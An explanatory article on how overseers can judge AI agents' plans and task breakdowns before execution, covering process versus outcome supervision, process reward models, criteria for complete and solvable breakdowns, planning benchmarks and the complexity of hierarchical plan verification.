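# Supervising Plans and Task Breakdowns Before Their Results Are Known

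## Why planning steps are hard to mark right or wrong

A plan is a set of steps that someone expects to lead to a goal. People write plans for jobs too big to do in one go, and AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and act over many steps, now often start large tasks by writing a plan or a breakdown. A breakdown divides a task into subtasks and gives their order and dependencies. The executor of a subtask is the person, model or software that carries it out. The overseer is the person or system that judges the plan and decides whether anyone may use it, or whether the model that wrote it should get a reward. The overseer usually has to decide before any step has been carried out.

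Suppose a company asks an agent how to move its customer database to a new server. Here are two breakdowns that a competent engineer would accept and one that they should send back.

| | Overnight plan | Live-copy plan | No-backup plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Back up the database to a third machine | Back up the database to a third machine | At midnight, stop the website from changing records |
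| 2 | At midnight, stop the website from changing records | Set the new server to copy every record, and every later change, while the website runs | Copy all records to the new server |
| 3 | Copy all records to the new server | Wait until the new server has caught up | Count the records on both servers |
| 4 | Count the records on both servers | Count the records on both servers | Connect the website to the new server and wipe the old one |
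| 5 | Connect the website to the new server and wipe the old one | Connect the website to the new server and wipe the old one | |

The overnight plan is simple but closes the shop for a few hours. The live-copy plan keeps the shop open but gives the engineer more chances to make a mistake. The no-backup plan works on most nights, but on a bad night the copying garbles every accented letter. The record count still matches because no record is missing, so the agent wipes the old server. The company finds out three weeks later, when a customer named Zoë complains that her name is garbled on her invoice. Without a backup, the company can't recover the names.

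### Judging results and judging steps

Under outcome supervision, the company gives feedback on the final result. It carries out the move, checks whether the website works and the records are intact, and rewards or corrects the agent accordingly. Under process supervision, the overseer gives feedback on each step, and can do so for a written plan before the move begins.

Human attention is expensive, so developers often train a reward model, whose score stands in for the overseer's judgement. An outcome reward model takes in the task and a complete attempt, and gives out the probability that the final answer is correct. A process reward model (PRM) takes in the task, the earlier steps and the step under judgement. If $q$ is the task and $s_1, \ldots, s_t$ are the steps, then its output, in notation close to that of *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*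 (2024), is an estimate of

$$p_t = P(s_t \text{ is correct} \mid q, s_1, \ldots, s_{t-1}).$$

This formula applies only if $s_t$ is either correct or incorrect, and most of the difficulty with plans is that a step may be neither.

A model judge is a general language model prompted to grade something, and it needs no special training. *Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Barth and colleagues, 2025) describes its output as either a preference between two candidates or a single grade, with an explanation. Researchers already use such judges on plans. The judge in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) must assess the initial plan against the tools available when the agent wrote it, and must ignore the record of what the agent then did, even if that record is in its input. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) withholds the record from the judge entirely.

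People discussed the distinction between supervising process and supervising outcomes informally before anyone tested it. Ought, a research organisation, argued for supervising process in a 2022 essay. Later that year, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reported the first thorough comparison for language models, on grade-school maths. A model trained only on final answers got 23.5% of the problems wrong, close to the 22.3% for a model trained to imitate human worked solutions. But among problems with a correct final answer, the answer-trained model had made at least one bad step in 19.8% of cases, against 11.4% for the imitation-trained model.

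Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (*Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023) then collected about 800,000 human step labels on much harder problems, and found that process supervision clearly beat outcome supervision on final answers too. They scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct (ten steps at 0.95 each give about 0.60), then picked the highest-scoring of many attempts. On recent exam questions, this picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for an outcome reward model. The two training sets were not comparable, but a smaller experiment with matched data also favored process supervision. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier result to the amount of step-level data.

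### A step of algebra and a step of a plan

One problem that Lightman and colleagues showed their labellers leads to the equation $5x = 2(3x - 7)$, and the next step is $5x = 6x - 14$. Anyone who can multiply out a bracket can check that step without considering who wrote it, what comes next, or whether a neater method exists.

The step "at midnight, stop the website from changing records" is an instruction, so it is not true or false. It is a good step in the overnight plan, because a record that changes during the copying may end up wrong on the new server. It would defeat the purpose of the live-copy plan, which is to keep the website running. To mark the step, the overseer has to read the lines around it and know what the company can put up with.

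Model judges can mistake a necessary step for an error. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) used them to check action sequences for household tasks. In a plan for setting a dinner table, a judge marked a second instruction to pick up a plate for removal as a repeat, although it referred to the second plate.

Even in mathematics, some steps are hard to mark right or wrong. Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers a "neutral" option alongside positive and negative, partly for steps that are technically valid but a poor idea, and they withheld reference solutions so as not to bias labellers towards one path. Uesato and colleagues found that annotators often disagreed even about school arithmetic. The 19.8% above falls to 7.9% if only errors that both raters marked count, and rises to 31.7% if one rater's mark is enough. Still, most steps in mathematics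 can be checked, while a great many planning steps are valid but may not be a good idea.

A mistake also affects the other steps differently in a plan than in a chain of reasoning. In a chain of reasoning, later steps build on an early error, so it is no longer clear what it means for each of them to be correct. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) therefore labels the whole sequence of steps so far. In a plan, a bad step often does less damage to the others. Counting the records on both servers, for example, is as sensible in the no-backup plan as in the other two. Finding the first error is a reasonable way to grade a proof, but it can leave most of a plan ungraded.

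### Where the difficulty comes from

The most obvious difficulty is that several plans may be acceptable. An overseer who treats the overnight plan as the answer key will mark the middle of the live-copy plan wrong, even though it is fine. *How2Everything* (2026), which grades how-to procedures, gives a model judge one reliable procedure and warns that others may be valid. The judge then looks only for critical failures, meaning problems that prevent the goal or make the steps unusable as instructions. This standard allows for the live-copy plan, but it is also lenient toward the no-backup plan, because a missing backup does not prevent the goal on most nights. Loosening the standard enough to admit good alternatives tends to admit some bad plans too, so an overseer needs explicit criteria, such as whether the subtasks cover everything the task requires, to distinguish good plans from bad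 ones.

How good a plan is also depends on who or what carries it out. The live-copy plan is probably better if the company employs an engineer who has set up continuous copying before, but it is useless for an agent whose only tool copies files. Similarly, "copy all records to the new server" is a complete instruction for an engineer who habitually checks the text settings, but it is dangerous for a script that doesn't check them.

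Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, build this dependence into their definition. They argue that an agent's actions have no clear-cut correctness: an agent that clicks the wrong button on a website can press "back", and an agent that wants to post a comment may first have to leave the page to log in. So they drop correctness and score an action by its prospects,

$$Q^{\pi}(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s, a)}\,[\,r(\tau)\,],$$

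where $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action, $\tau$ a continuation to the end of the task, $r(\tau)$ the final reward between 0 and 1, and $\pi$ the policy, that is, the particular model that carries on from there. They add a second quantity for progress, the change in this value from one step to the next. The definition is workable, and it gives up on the idea that a step is good or bad in itself. Change $\pi$ and the same step gets a different score. Labels estimated by letting a model finish the task several times have this property, whereas human labels, as *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out, do not tie the reward model to one policy.

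Omissions are awkward in a different way, because there is no step to mark. Each of the four lines of the no-backup plan is fine. A PRM that scores them one at a time could give all four a high probability, and the product of those probabilities would also be high, even though the plan is missing a backup step.

There is good evidence that model judges are bad at noticing omissions, though it comes from outside planning. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made copies of clinical notes with a single error in each and measured how often a judge scored the flawed copy below the clean one, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight judge designs, the result was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was something added or altered, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was something left out. Rewording the prompt and taking votes did not produce usable detection. Having the model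 first list the facts established in the consultation and then check the note for each one helped, but the more sensitive of two such methods caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. In a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness may be specific to current models.

It's unclear how far this carries over to plans. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found a similar weakness in models comparing a document with a shortened copy, but it did not test omitted reasoning steps, and it predicts that realistic cases will be harder. Plans are harder in at least one respect, because the list of what a clinical note should contain can be drawn from a transcript, and a plan has no equivalent source. However, the judges of household plans did notice when a plan included slicing the bread but not assembling the sandwich. I can't say why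 without a test, but one difference is that the household goal names the sandwich, while "move the database" does not mention a backup.

Finally, a fault may show only many steps later, as it did for Zoë. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had experts identify the component and step responsible for each failure. Planning and coordinating components caused 18 to 29% of the failures, often through a bad task breakdown whose effects surfaced only later. The researchers then tested whether language models could find the step responsible. In Magentic-One, a system in which one coordinating agent directs several specialists, these steps were concentrated early in the run, but the models found only 8% of those in the first third, compared with 52% of those in the last third.

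### Why the overseer cannot just wait

Because plans are hard to judge in advance, it is sometimes better to run them and judge the results. Uesato and colleagues suggest using outcome feedback wherever success can be measured reliably and completely. They point out that process feedback requires the overseer to understand more about the task. For example, someone can optimise a chip layout for power use and area without knowing how to design chips, but they would need that knowledge to mark the design steps.

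Learning from outcomes works badly for the database move because wiping the old server is irreversible. The overseer would learn about backups by losing customers' records. The company could rehearse on a test copy, which would help a good deal. Rehearsal would help less with the tasks that interest Ought, such as institutional planning, policy and forecasts over decades, where collecting outcomes ranges from expensive to impossible. For those tasks, the overseer can only judge beforehand whether an action looks good.

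A flawed plan can also succeed by luck. If one move in fifty mangles the text, the no-backup plan still gets full marks the other forty-nine times. It also finishes sooner because it skips a step, so an overseer who looks only at results and speed will usually prefer it to the overnight plan. Something similar happens in mathematics, though lucky successes are less likely there. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that on a set of hard problems, models trained on outcomes gave correct answers 80.1% of the time and correct reasoning 39.7% of the time, according to human experts. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, a model writes that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still reaches the right total.

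When a plan fails, it is often unclear which step caused the failure. A run may fail because one action lacked a precondition or because the agent never got anywhere near the goal, and *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) objects that evaluation by outcome alone does not distinguish the two. Lightman and colleagues think this difficulty explains why process supervision did so well in their experiments, since a reward model trained on outcomes has to infer where each wrong solution went wrong.

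Finding the decisive step in a failed task is hard even afterwards, with full records. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a model that had the correct answer and could search the complete log named the decisive step 30.3% of the time, and 33.3% when it could also rerun parts of the task. These models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. People find it difficult too. The annotation guide in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) allows annotators "some subjectivity" and has them settle uncertain cases by discussion and a vote.

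Part of the difficulty comes from asking which step caused the failure. Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest one after which failure is inevitable. By that definition, the decisive step on the night the accented letters went missing was wiping the old server, since until then someone could have copied the records again. The overnight plan contains the same step, but there it does no lasting harm. The fault the overseer should have caught was the missing backup, which has no step number because it is an omission.

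## Setting the criteria for a good breakdown

The overseer of the database move had to notice that the plan had no backup. To catch an omission like this, it works better to decide first what any good breakdown of the task must include, and then check the plan for it. Reading the plan line by line is a poor way to find what is missing, because every line that is there looks fine.

### Four criteria

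A breakdown is sound if each subtask is correctly stated and contributes to the task in the way the plan assumes. It is complete if the subtasks together cover everything the task requires, and non-redundant if no subtask is irrelevant or repeats another. It is solvable if some available executor can carry out each subtask. *Agent-Oriented Planning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) proposes design principles close to the last three, for systems in which one language model, the planner, assigns subtasks to several specialised agents. The paper does not list soundness as a principle, but one of its examples shows why it should.

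A subtask can be unsound because it is wrongly stated. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026), a human plan for a car search specified Audis made between 1992 and 2015, while a model's plan told the executor to filter for model years before 2015. Any executor could follow that instruction, but the results would include a car from 1985 and omit every car from 2015. A clear subtask can also fail to do what the plan assumes. The no-backup plan assumes that the old server is safe to wipe if the record counts match, but the counts also matched on the night the names were garbled.

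Executors don't reliably repair a badly stated subtask. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave a Claude model a chain of arithmetic steps and introduced a fault into one of them. When a tool failed, the model did the arithmetic itself and reached the right final answer every time. When the instruction was ambiguous, it reached the right answer in only 30% of 30 runs. When the same sums were presented as a loan application, it was right 70% of the time after a tool failure and 40% of the time after an ambiguous instruction.

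As an example of an incomplete breakdown, suppose someone asks how many passengers a plane carries in total if it has room for 300, flies full from Brazil to Nigeria and returns three-quarters full. The planner asks for the number on the way out, then the number on the way back, then the total. No subtask mentions the plane's capacity of 300, so an agent that sees only its own subtask can't work out the number for either flight, even though the three subtasks seem to cover the whole job.

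Redundancy is easier to spot. A breakdown of "how much more does a BMW X5 cost than a Tesla Model 3?" is redundant if it looks up the BMW's price twice or looks up either car's top speed.

A breakdown fails on solvability if it includes a step to phone both dealers but none of the agents can make calls. Planners often miss this kind of fault. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed necessary tools from 100 of the 4,209 planning problems in their *Agent Planning Benchmark*. The right response was to say the task was impossible. GPT-5 did so 75% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 16%.

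### Tin, copper and the right size of subtask

Whether a subtask is solvable depends on who gets it. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a question: how much tin, added to 100 kg of copper, lowers the melting point of the mixture to 800 °C? An obvious breakdown is:

1. Determine the melting point of tin and copper.
2. Calculate the amount of tin that brings the melting point of the mixture down to 800 °C, given 100 kg of copper.

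If the planner sends the first subtask to a search agent, the result may be poor because a single web search has to cover two metals. Splitting the subtask into one search for tin and one for copper fixes this. But the same system also has a commonsense agent, which answers from the model's stored knowledge, including the melting points of metals. For this agent, the split adds a call and probably gains nothing. The planner can't easily tell, because the agent's description mentions only "commonsense reasoning" and not how much of this knowledge the agent has. A metallurgist could take the whole question as one task. The overseer therefore can't judge whether this breakdown has the right level of detail without knowing who will carry it out.

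The improved breakdown, with its two searches and a calculation, could pass a check against the three principles of Li and colleagues, because it is solvable, keeps every number in the question and repeats nothing. But the calculation also needs the copper–tin phase diagram, a chart of the temperatures at which different mixtures melt, and no subtask looks it up. An alloy does not melt at the weighted average of its ingredients' melting points, so an agent that draws a straight line from copper's 1,085 °C to tin's 232 °C will answer about 50 kg, well above the true figure. The overseer also has to check the plan's soundness by asking whether the two melting points would be enough to settle the answer.

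Splitting a plan into smaller steps doesn't always improve it. Aghzal and colleagues had models write plans for tasks on live websites and another model try to carry them out. In plans written in plain English, 68% of the splits turned a subgoal that the executor couldn't achieve into smaller ones that it could. But splitting a subgoal that was already compact could make it harder to carry out.

Some systems decide whether to split a task before any work begins. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) gives each request a score from 0 to 10 based on its length, number of requirements, range of subjects, tools needed and depth of reasoning, and by default splits it at 7 or above. Switching off the splitting lowered average accuracy by 3.3 percentage points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 5.5 points for one with 32 billion. In this system the model that does the work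 also writes the breakdown, and a weak model probably writes worse ones. This may explain why the smaller model gained less from splitting, when it might be expected to gain more. The score depends only on the request, so the decision whether to split is the same for weak and strong models.

### How Agent-Oriented Planning checks a breakdown

Li and colleagues turned their principles into a procedure called Agent-Oriented Planning (AOP). The planner receives the question and a short description of each agent. It then writes a first breakdown that lists each subtask with its assigned agent, the reason for that choice and the earlier subtasks it depends on. They had meant to make splitting the task and choosing the agents separate steps, but found that the planner did better when it did both at once.

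A detector, which is a language model with a special prompt, then lists the key elements of the question and checks that at least one subtask deals with each. It also looks for dependencies the planner overlooked, pairs of subtasks that do the same thing, and subtasks that contribute nothing. The worked example in its prompt is the plane with room for 300, where the recommended repair is to add the missing number to both passenger subtasks.

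The detector takes its list from the wording of the question, though, so it could still pass the no-backup plan.

Solvability is more expensive to check. The direct way is to send every subtask to every agent and see who succeeds, which takes $m \times n$ calls for $m$ subtasks and $n$ agents. AOP instead uses a reward model that predicts how well an agent would do without calling it. To get training data, Li and colleagues had the planner break down many questions and pick half of the available agents for each subtask. They ran those agents and had a scorer, usually a language model, grade every response for correctness, relevance and completeness. A fixed rule combines the three grades into one score from 0 to 8. Training then minimises the squared difference between this score and the prediction:

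$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\frac{1}{m_k\,l}\sum_{i,j}\bigl(M_\theta(q_{k,i}, d_{k,i,j}) - s_{k,i,j}\bigr)^2$$

Here $K$ is the number of training questions, $m_k$ is the number of subtasks in question $k$, and $l$ is the number of agents tried on each subtask. The inner sum runs over every pairing of a subtask $i$ with an agent $j$ that tried it. The text of the subtask is $q_{k,i}$, the description of the agent is $d_{k,i,j}$, the score of its response is $s_{k,i,j}$, and $M_\theta$ is the reward model with parameters $\theta$. The averaging keeps questions with many subtasks from counting more than questions with few.

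A high score from $M_\theta$ is evidence only that a subtask is solvable, because the model's inputs are that subtask and one agent's description. Without the original question or the other subtasks, the model can predict that the search agent will find a car's top speed, but it can't detect that this information is unnecessary.

What happens next depends on the prediction:

- If the score for the proposed agent is high (5 or more), AOP accepts the assignment. If it is lower, the reward model scores all the other agents too and picks the best.
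- If even the best agent's score is very low (1 or less), the planner must replan the subtask.
- In between, AOP compares the subtask with a record of subtasks that each agent has already solved. If it finds a similar one, it assumes that the wording is at fault and has the planner re-describe the subtask in the style of the solved one. "Assess the population of China in 2022" becomes "Determine the population of China in 2022".
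- If it finds nothing similar, it assumes that the subtask is too big for one agent and has the planner split it further.

The comparison with past subtasks is a rough guide, since subtasks with similar wording can differ in size. If the search agent has already found the melting point of iron, AOP might well reword "determine the melting point of tin and copper" when it should split it.

Li and colleagues first tried instructing the planner to avoid omissions and repetition, but more than 15% of questions still produced an incomplete or redundant breakdown. Most of these failures were probably omissions. When a language model later graded breakdowns by GPT-4o, it judged 82.2% of them complete and 98.6% free of redundancy. With AOP, the figures were 96.9% and 99.3%.

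The checks also improved the answers. On 292 questions that mostly need a lookup and some arithmetic, AOP with GPT-4o was right 43.7% of the time. Without the detector it was right 36.6% of the time, and without the reward model 38.7%. GPT-4o with no breakdown was right 33.3% of the time, slightly better than a GPT-4o planner with no checks, at 30.0%. AOP took about six times as long as asking GPT-4o directly.

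These results are dated, since GPT-4o came out in 2024 and planners have improved a great deal since then. On the harder tasks of the Agent Planning Benchmark, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o left out part of the task in 33.5% of its full plans, compared with 2.9% for GPT-5. A detector would probably add less to a current planner, at least on questions as short as these. The most common fault in GPT-5's plans was breaking an explicit constraint, at 16.4%, and AOP has no separate check for that.

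### Three ways to score a breakdown

An overseer who wants to grade many breakdowns, or to train a model on the grades, needs a scoring method. The overseer can compare each breakdown with a list of criteria, a reference breakdown, or a human-written plan. Each method gives low scores to some plans that would have worked.

Sun and colleagues use criteria, in the form of six types of error:

- misunderstanding the goal
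- stopping early or leaving out part of the task
- breaking a constraint
- faulty logic, such as using a result that no earlier step has produced
- misusing a tool
- inventing a tool or a fact

Most of these are failures of soundness, completeness or solvability. None is specifically for redundancy, so a padded plan can get full marks. (Test sets for process reward models, such as Socratic-PRMBench, have error lists of their own.)

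Some evidence suggests that an explicit list helps. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 criticised the plans of a weaker model, InternVL3.5-241B, which then revised them. The share of correct plans rose from 22% to 43% when the request was for general criticism, and to 60% when it included the six error types. The same list defined what counted as correct, so part of the gain may come from knowing the marking scheme. But in two separate test environments, executors also did somewhat better with plans that had gone through one round of this criticism.

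The benchmark gives its judge one valid plan as a reference and instructs it to assess whether the plan under review would work, regardless of whether it resembles the reference. The main judge, Gemini 3 Pro, mostly does this. It rejected four of the 54 plans that human annotators had marked as correct but different from the reference, and four of the 213 correct plans that followed it. That suggests a small bias against alternatives, but GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern as judge, and the numbers are too small to settle the question. Without the reference, Gemini 3 Pro's overall agreement with humans fell from 92.2% to 80.8%, so even a judge that works from criteria seems to benefit from seeing one way to do the task.

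The benchmark's special rules are more likely to reject valid plans. In some problems, Sun and colleagues add decoy tools, which a language model designed to look relevant but be useless. They count any use of a decoy as an error, so a plan fails even if its only flaw is one harmless extra lookup. With decoys, GPT-5's rate of correct plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%, and it's unclear how many of the newly rejected plans would have failed in practice. In another problem, the agent must find a pizza place on Google Maps after the benchmark has removed its ability to click. The benchmark accepts only a refusal, but the agent can still type and press keys, and someone who knows the keyboard shortcuts might be able to complete the task.

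OrchestraBench scores each breakdown against a reference breakdown. Each task combines the results of two small calculations in a third, such as $(3+5) \times (2+7)$, so the reference has three steps, with results 8, 9 and 72. Delegation fidelity is the share of these results that a breakdown recovers. Granularity error measures the difference in the number of steps, and another measure counts wasted subtasks. In 40 runs, a Claude model that planned its steps had a fidelity of 1.00 and one that answered in a single step had 0.37, although both got the right answer every time.

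Chen, Gu and colleagues defend the low mark by arguing that a single-step answer gives a planner nothing to delegate, audit or recover from. That is a fair reason to want a breakdown, but not to insist on the reference breakdown. Someone could multiply out the brackets and add 6, 21, 10 and 35. Each of those steps is easy to delegate and check, yet only the final 72 matches the reference. The test is also very small and uses sums that the model can do anyway, so it can't show whether fidelity predicts success on tasks where the breakdown makes a difference.

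Aghzal and colleagues compare models' plans with human plans for 104 web tasks, using two decision trees. The first labels each human step a perfect match if exactly one model step matches it, a partial match if the model's plan captures only part of it, decomposed if several model steps make it up, and missing otherwise. The second labels a model step unmatched if it corresponds to no human step. GPT-5-nano's plain-English plans perfectly matched 60.6% of the human steps, decomposed 29.5% and missed 4.2%, while 29.4% of the model's own steps were unmatched.

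Some unmatched steps are useful, although Aghzal and colleagues read the decomposed and unmatched steps as signs of plans that are too detailed and noisy. Their reading surely fits some steps, but one unmatched step is an instruction to try a different search if the first finds no suitable guide to a video game, which is a sensible precaution. In another task, the user wants to know what deals a Six Flags amusement park offers. The human plan stops after going to the park's page and then to its ticket store. A model's plan ends by extracting the deals, as the user asked, but that step counts as unmatched under the rules of the trees.

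Plans that matched human plans more closely were not more useful. When GPT-5-nano replanned after a failed attempt, its plain-English plans matched the human ones less well (perfect matches fell to 56.1%), but the executor completed substantially more of their subgoals. By then the model had seen the website, so it had reason to depart from the human plan.

Criteria are the best of the three for deciding whether to use a plan. A reference or human plan is still useful to a judge as an example of what the task involves. Using one as a source of rewards is riskier, because a model rewarded for matching it will tend to learn its route and number of steps, even when another route is better.

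### When the criteria conflict

AOP's detector checks whether any two subtasks contain identical information and requirements. In the overnight plan, "back up the database to a third machine" and "copy all records to the new server" both copy every record, and the website would run on the new server without the backup. A checker that applied the non-redundancy criterion literally might recommend deleting the backup, which would turn the overnight plan into the no-backup plan.

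Li and colleagues see part of this problem. They want to remove redundancy between subtasks but keep it between agents, so that if one agent becomes unavailable, another with similar abilities can take over. But backups, second checks and fallback searches are themselves subtasks, so this rule could remove them. A better test is to imagine the plan without the step and with something else going wrong. Without the backup, a bad copy destroys customers' names, whereas skipping the second lookup of the BMW's price matters very little unless the first source is unreliable.

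Solvability can also conflict with completeness. Splitting a subtask makes each piece easier, but it adds another point where information can be lost, as happened with the 300. Splitting can also create overlaps, so AOP gives the planner the whole existing breakdown when requesting a further split.

If the overseer has to choose, some redundancy is usually better than the risk of an omission, because an unnecessary step wastes time while a missing one can defeat the purpose of the task. But too much redundancy is also a problem, since the overseer has to read every extra step and any of them can fail. If the grades feed into training, ignoring redundancy altogether also encourages the model to pad its plans with precautions.

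### A checklist for the overseer

For tasks that someone can describe formally, there are exact logical conditions under which the subtasks add up to the whole. For the rest, these checks cover the four criteria:

1. Before reading the plan, write down what the task requires. Include what the request takes for granted, such as what must not be lost and what must keep running.
2. For each requirement, find the subtask that meets it. If there isn't one, the plan is incomplete, however good its steps are.
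3. For each subtask, name the executor and check that it has the tools, permissions and knowledge to do the work. If nobody can do it, ask for a different subtask, a clearer description or a further split. If none of those helps, the task may be impossible with the executors available.
4. Read each subtask as the executor will, without the rest of the plan. Check that it contains the necessary names, numbers and limits, and that it has only one reasonable meaning.
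5. Ask what the plan relies on each subtask to establish, and whether success would really establish it. Matching record counts do not show that the names are intact.
6. Check that every step will have the results it needs by the time it starts, and look for anything that must happen before an irreversible step.
7. Imagine deleting each subtask. Call it redundant only if the plan would be no worse off, even on a night when another step fails.
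8. If the plan differs from the one you would have written, name the requirement it fails to meet before you reject it.

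## Checking a plan against a formal model of the task

A computer can check whether each step of a plan will have what it needs when it starts, but only after someone has described the task formally. This description, known as a model or domain, states which facts can hold, what each action requires and what it changes. The overseer uses judgement to write or approve the model, and checking a plan against it is mechanical.

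### Simulating the plan

In classical planning, a state is the set of facts that hold at one moment. An action $a$ has preconditions $\mathrm{pre}(a)$, which must hold before it, an add list $\mathrm{add}(a)$ of facts it makes true, and a delete list $\mathrm{del}(a)$ of facts it makes false. If all its preconditions hold in state $s$, the action is applicable and leads to the state

$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a).$$

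To validate a plan, a program starts from the initial state and applies this formula to each action in order. The plan is valid if every action is applicable in the state reached just before it and the final state contains the goal.

*Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) gives the example of someone who is locked in at home and wants to be outside with the keys. The plan is to get the keys, unlock the door and leave. Unlocking requires the keys, so a plan that begins with unlocking fails at its first action, and a validator can report the action and the missing fact. Validation is fast, even for long plans, so developers can use it to label training data for reward models.

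Simulation would catch a database plan that wipes the old server before copying the records. But it would pass the no-backup plan unless the model's author had made a backup a precondition of wiping the server.

### Tasks, methods and solutions

A hierarchical task network (HTN) lets a modeler specify how the work may be done, as well as what each action requires. Its tasks are either primitive or compound. A primitive task is an action, as in classical planning. A compound task cannot be executed directly, so a method must replace it with subtasks, which may be primitive or compound.

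Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015), in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification*, define a task network as a triple $(T, \prec, \alpha)$, where $T$ is a set of tasks, $\prec$ specifies which tasks must come before which others, and $\alpha$ gives each task its name, so that a plan can include "load the truck" twice. A method pairs a compound task with a network that may replace it. The new subtasks inherit the compound task's place in the order, so anything that had to come before it must now come before all of them. The model is totally ordered if every method puts its subtasks in one fixed sequence, and partially ordered otherwise.

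A plan is a solution if it can be executed from the initial state and can be obtained from the initial compound task by applying methods until only actions remain. The initial task usually takes the place of a separate goal.

Here is a small model based on the logistics example in Georgievski and Aiello (2014), *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*. A truck takes a box from a shop to the airport, and a plane takes it to another city. The truck and the plane start at the airport.

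| Compound task | Subtasks, in order |
|---|---|
| Deliver the box | Take the box to the airport; send the box by air |
| Take the box to the airport | Get the truck to the shop; load the truck; drive to the airport; unload the truck |
| Get the truck to the shop | Drive to the shop |
| Get the truck to the shop | (none) |
| Send the box by air | Scan the box; load the plane; fly; unload the plane |

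One of the two methods for getting the truck to the shop is empty, and it applies when the truck is already there. Loading requires the box and the vehicle to be in the same place, and the other actions have the obvious preconditions. Scanning the box doesn't change any facts in the model.

| | Full plan | Unscanned plan | Truckless plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drive to the shop | Drive to the shop | Load the truck |
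| 2 | Load the truck | Load the truck | Drive to the airport |
| 3 | Drive to the airport | Drive to the airport | Unload the truck |
| 4 | Unload the truck | Unload the truck | Scan the box |
| 5 | Scan the box | Load the plane | Load the plane |
| 6 | Load the plane | Fly | Fly |
| 7 | Fly | Unload the plane | Unload the plane |
| 8 | Unload the plane | | |

The full plan is a solution because each action makes the next one possible, and the methods generate exactly this sequence if the truck has to drive to the shop.

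The unscanned plan is also executable and gets the box to the right city, so a classical validator with that goal would pass it. But it is not a solution under the HTN, because the only method for sending a box by air includes a scan, so no combination of methods produces this plan. Checking against the HTN therefore detects the missing scan, even though the steps the plan does contain are fine.

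The plan without the drive follows from the methods, because the empty method allows the drive to be left out. But the plan fails at its first action because the truck is still at the airport.

The author could have caught the missing scan without a hierarchy by having the scan action add a fact that the loading action requires. But HTNs can express some restrictions that classical models can't, and some authors put basic facts about the world into the methods. *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2019) describes how a transport model can track each truck's location through its hierarchy alone. Simulating such a model's actions without the hierarchy would prove very little.

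A strict HTN also rejects harmless additions, such as a second scan of the box, because no method includes them. A variant called task insertion allows extra actions anywhere, as long as the rest of the plan follows from the methods. It would accept the second scan but still reject the plan with no scan, so it suits an overseer who would rather allow some redundancy than risk an omission.

Under the standard definition, which Behnke and colleagues use, a plan that leaves some steps unordered is executable if at least one order works. Some other formalisms require every order to work, which is safer if the executor will choose the order.

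### Why the hierarchy makes checking harder

A plan normally comes as a list of actions, without the hierarchy that produced it. To apply the second condition, the verifier has to reconstruct which methods could have produced which actions. This is easy for the delivery model, whose methods generate only two sequences. It gets difficult when methods leave tasks unordered, because the actions of different compound tasks can then interleave. If a plan delivers fifty identical boxes, the verifier may have to work out which "load the truck" action belongs to which delivery.

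Behnke and colleagues proved that HTN plan verification is NP-complete. A computer can confirm a correct and sufficiently detailed reconstruction in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. But no known algorithm always finds a reconstruction, or rules one out, in polynomial time.

Their proof hides a known hard puzzle inside a plan. The puzzle, vertex cover, asks whether $k$ guards standing at street junctions can watch every street from one of its ends. Take three junctions A, B and C, with a street between each pair, and one guard. The plan to verify contains nine actions: three visits to each junction. The initial task splits into these subtasks, in no particular order:

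- for each of the three streets, a task that becomes one visit to either end of that street
- for each of the two junctions without a guard, a task that becomes three visits to a single junction

The two tasks for unguarded junctions use up every visit to two of the junctions, say B and C. All three street tasks must then become visits to A, but the street between B and C doesn't touch A, so the reconstruction fails. Any other choice fails in the same way, so one guard is not enough. With two guards, only one junction is unguarded, some filler tasks account for the remaining visits, and the plan is a solution. A fast verifier for all such plans would therefore also provide a fast way to solve vertex cover.

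This construction uses no preconditions, effects, ordering constraints or recursion, and its hierarchy is only two levels deep, so simplifying the model in those respects doesn't make verification easy in general. In a totally ordered model, however, each compound task produces an unbroken stretch of the plan, and verification takes polynomial time.

Ordering constraints can also make a plan hard to verify, even without any hierarchy. In *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, Brand, Ganian and colleagues (2024) consider networks with no compound tasks left, where the verifier only has to match the plan's actions to the tasks. They cite a 2023 proof by Lin and Bercher that this is still NP-complete when the ordering constraints form separate stars, each with one central task linked to several others, even if the actions have no preconditions or effects.

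Brand and colleagues prove the same for separate chains with only two kinds of action. Suppose many cranes each have a fixed sequence of lifts and drops, and a combined log lists these actions without identifying the cranes. Deciding whether the log could have come from those sequences is hard in general, even though each sequence is simple.

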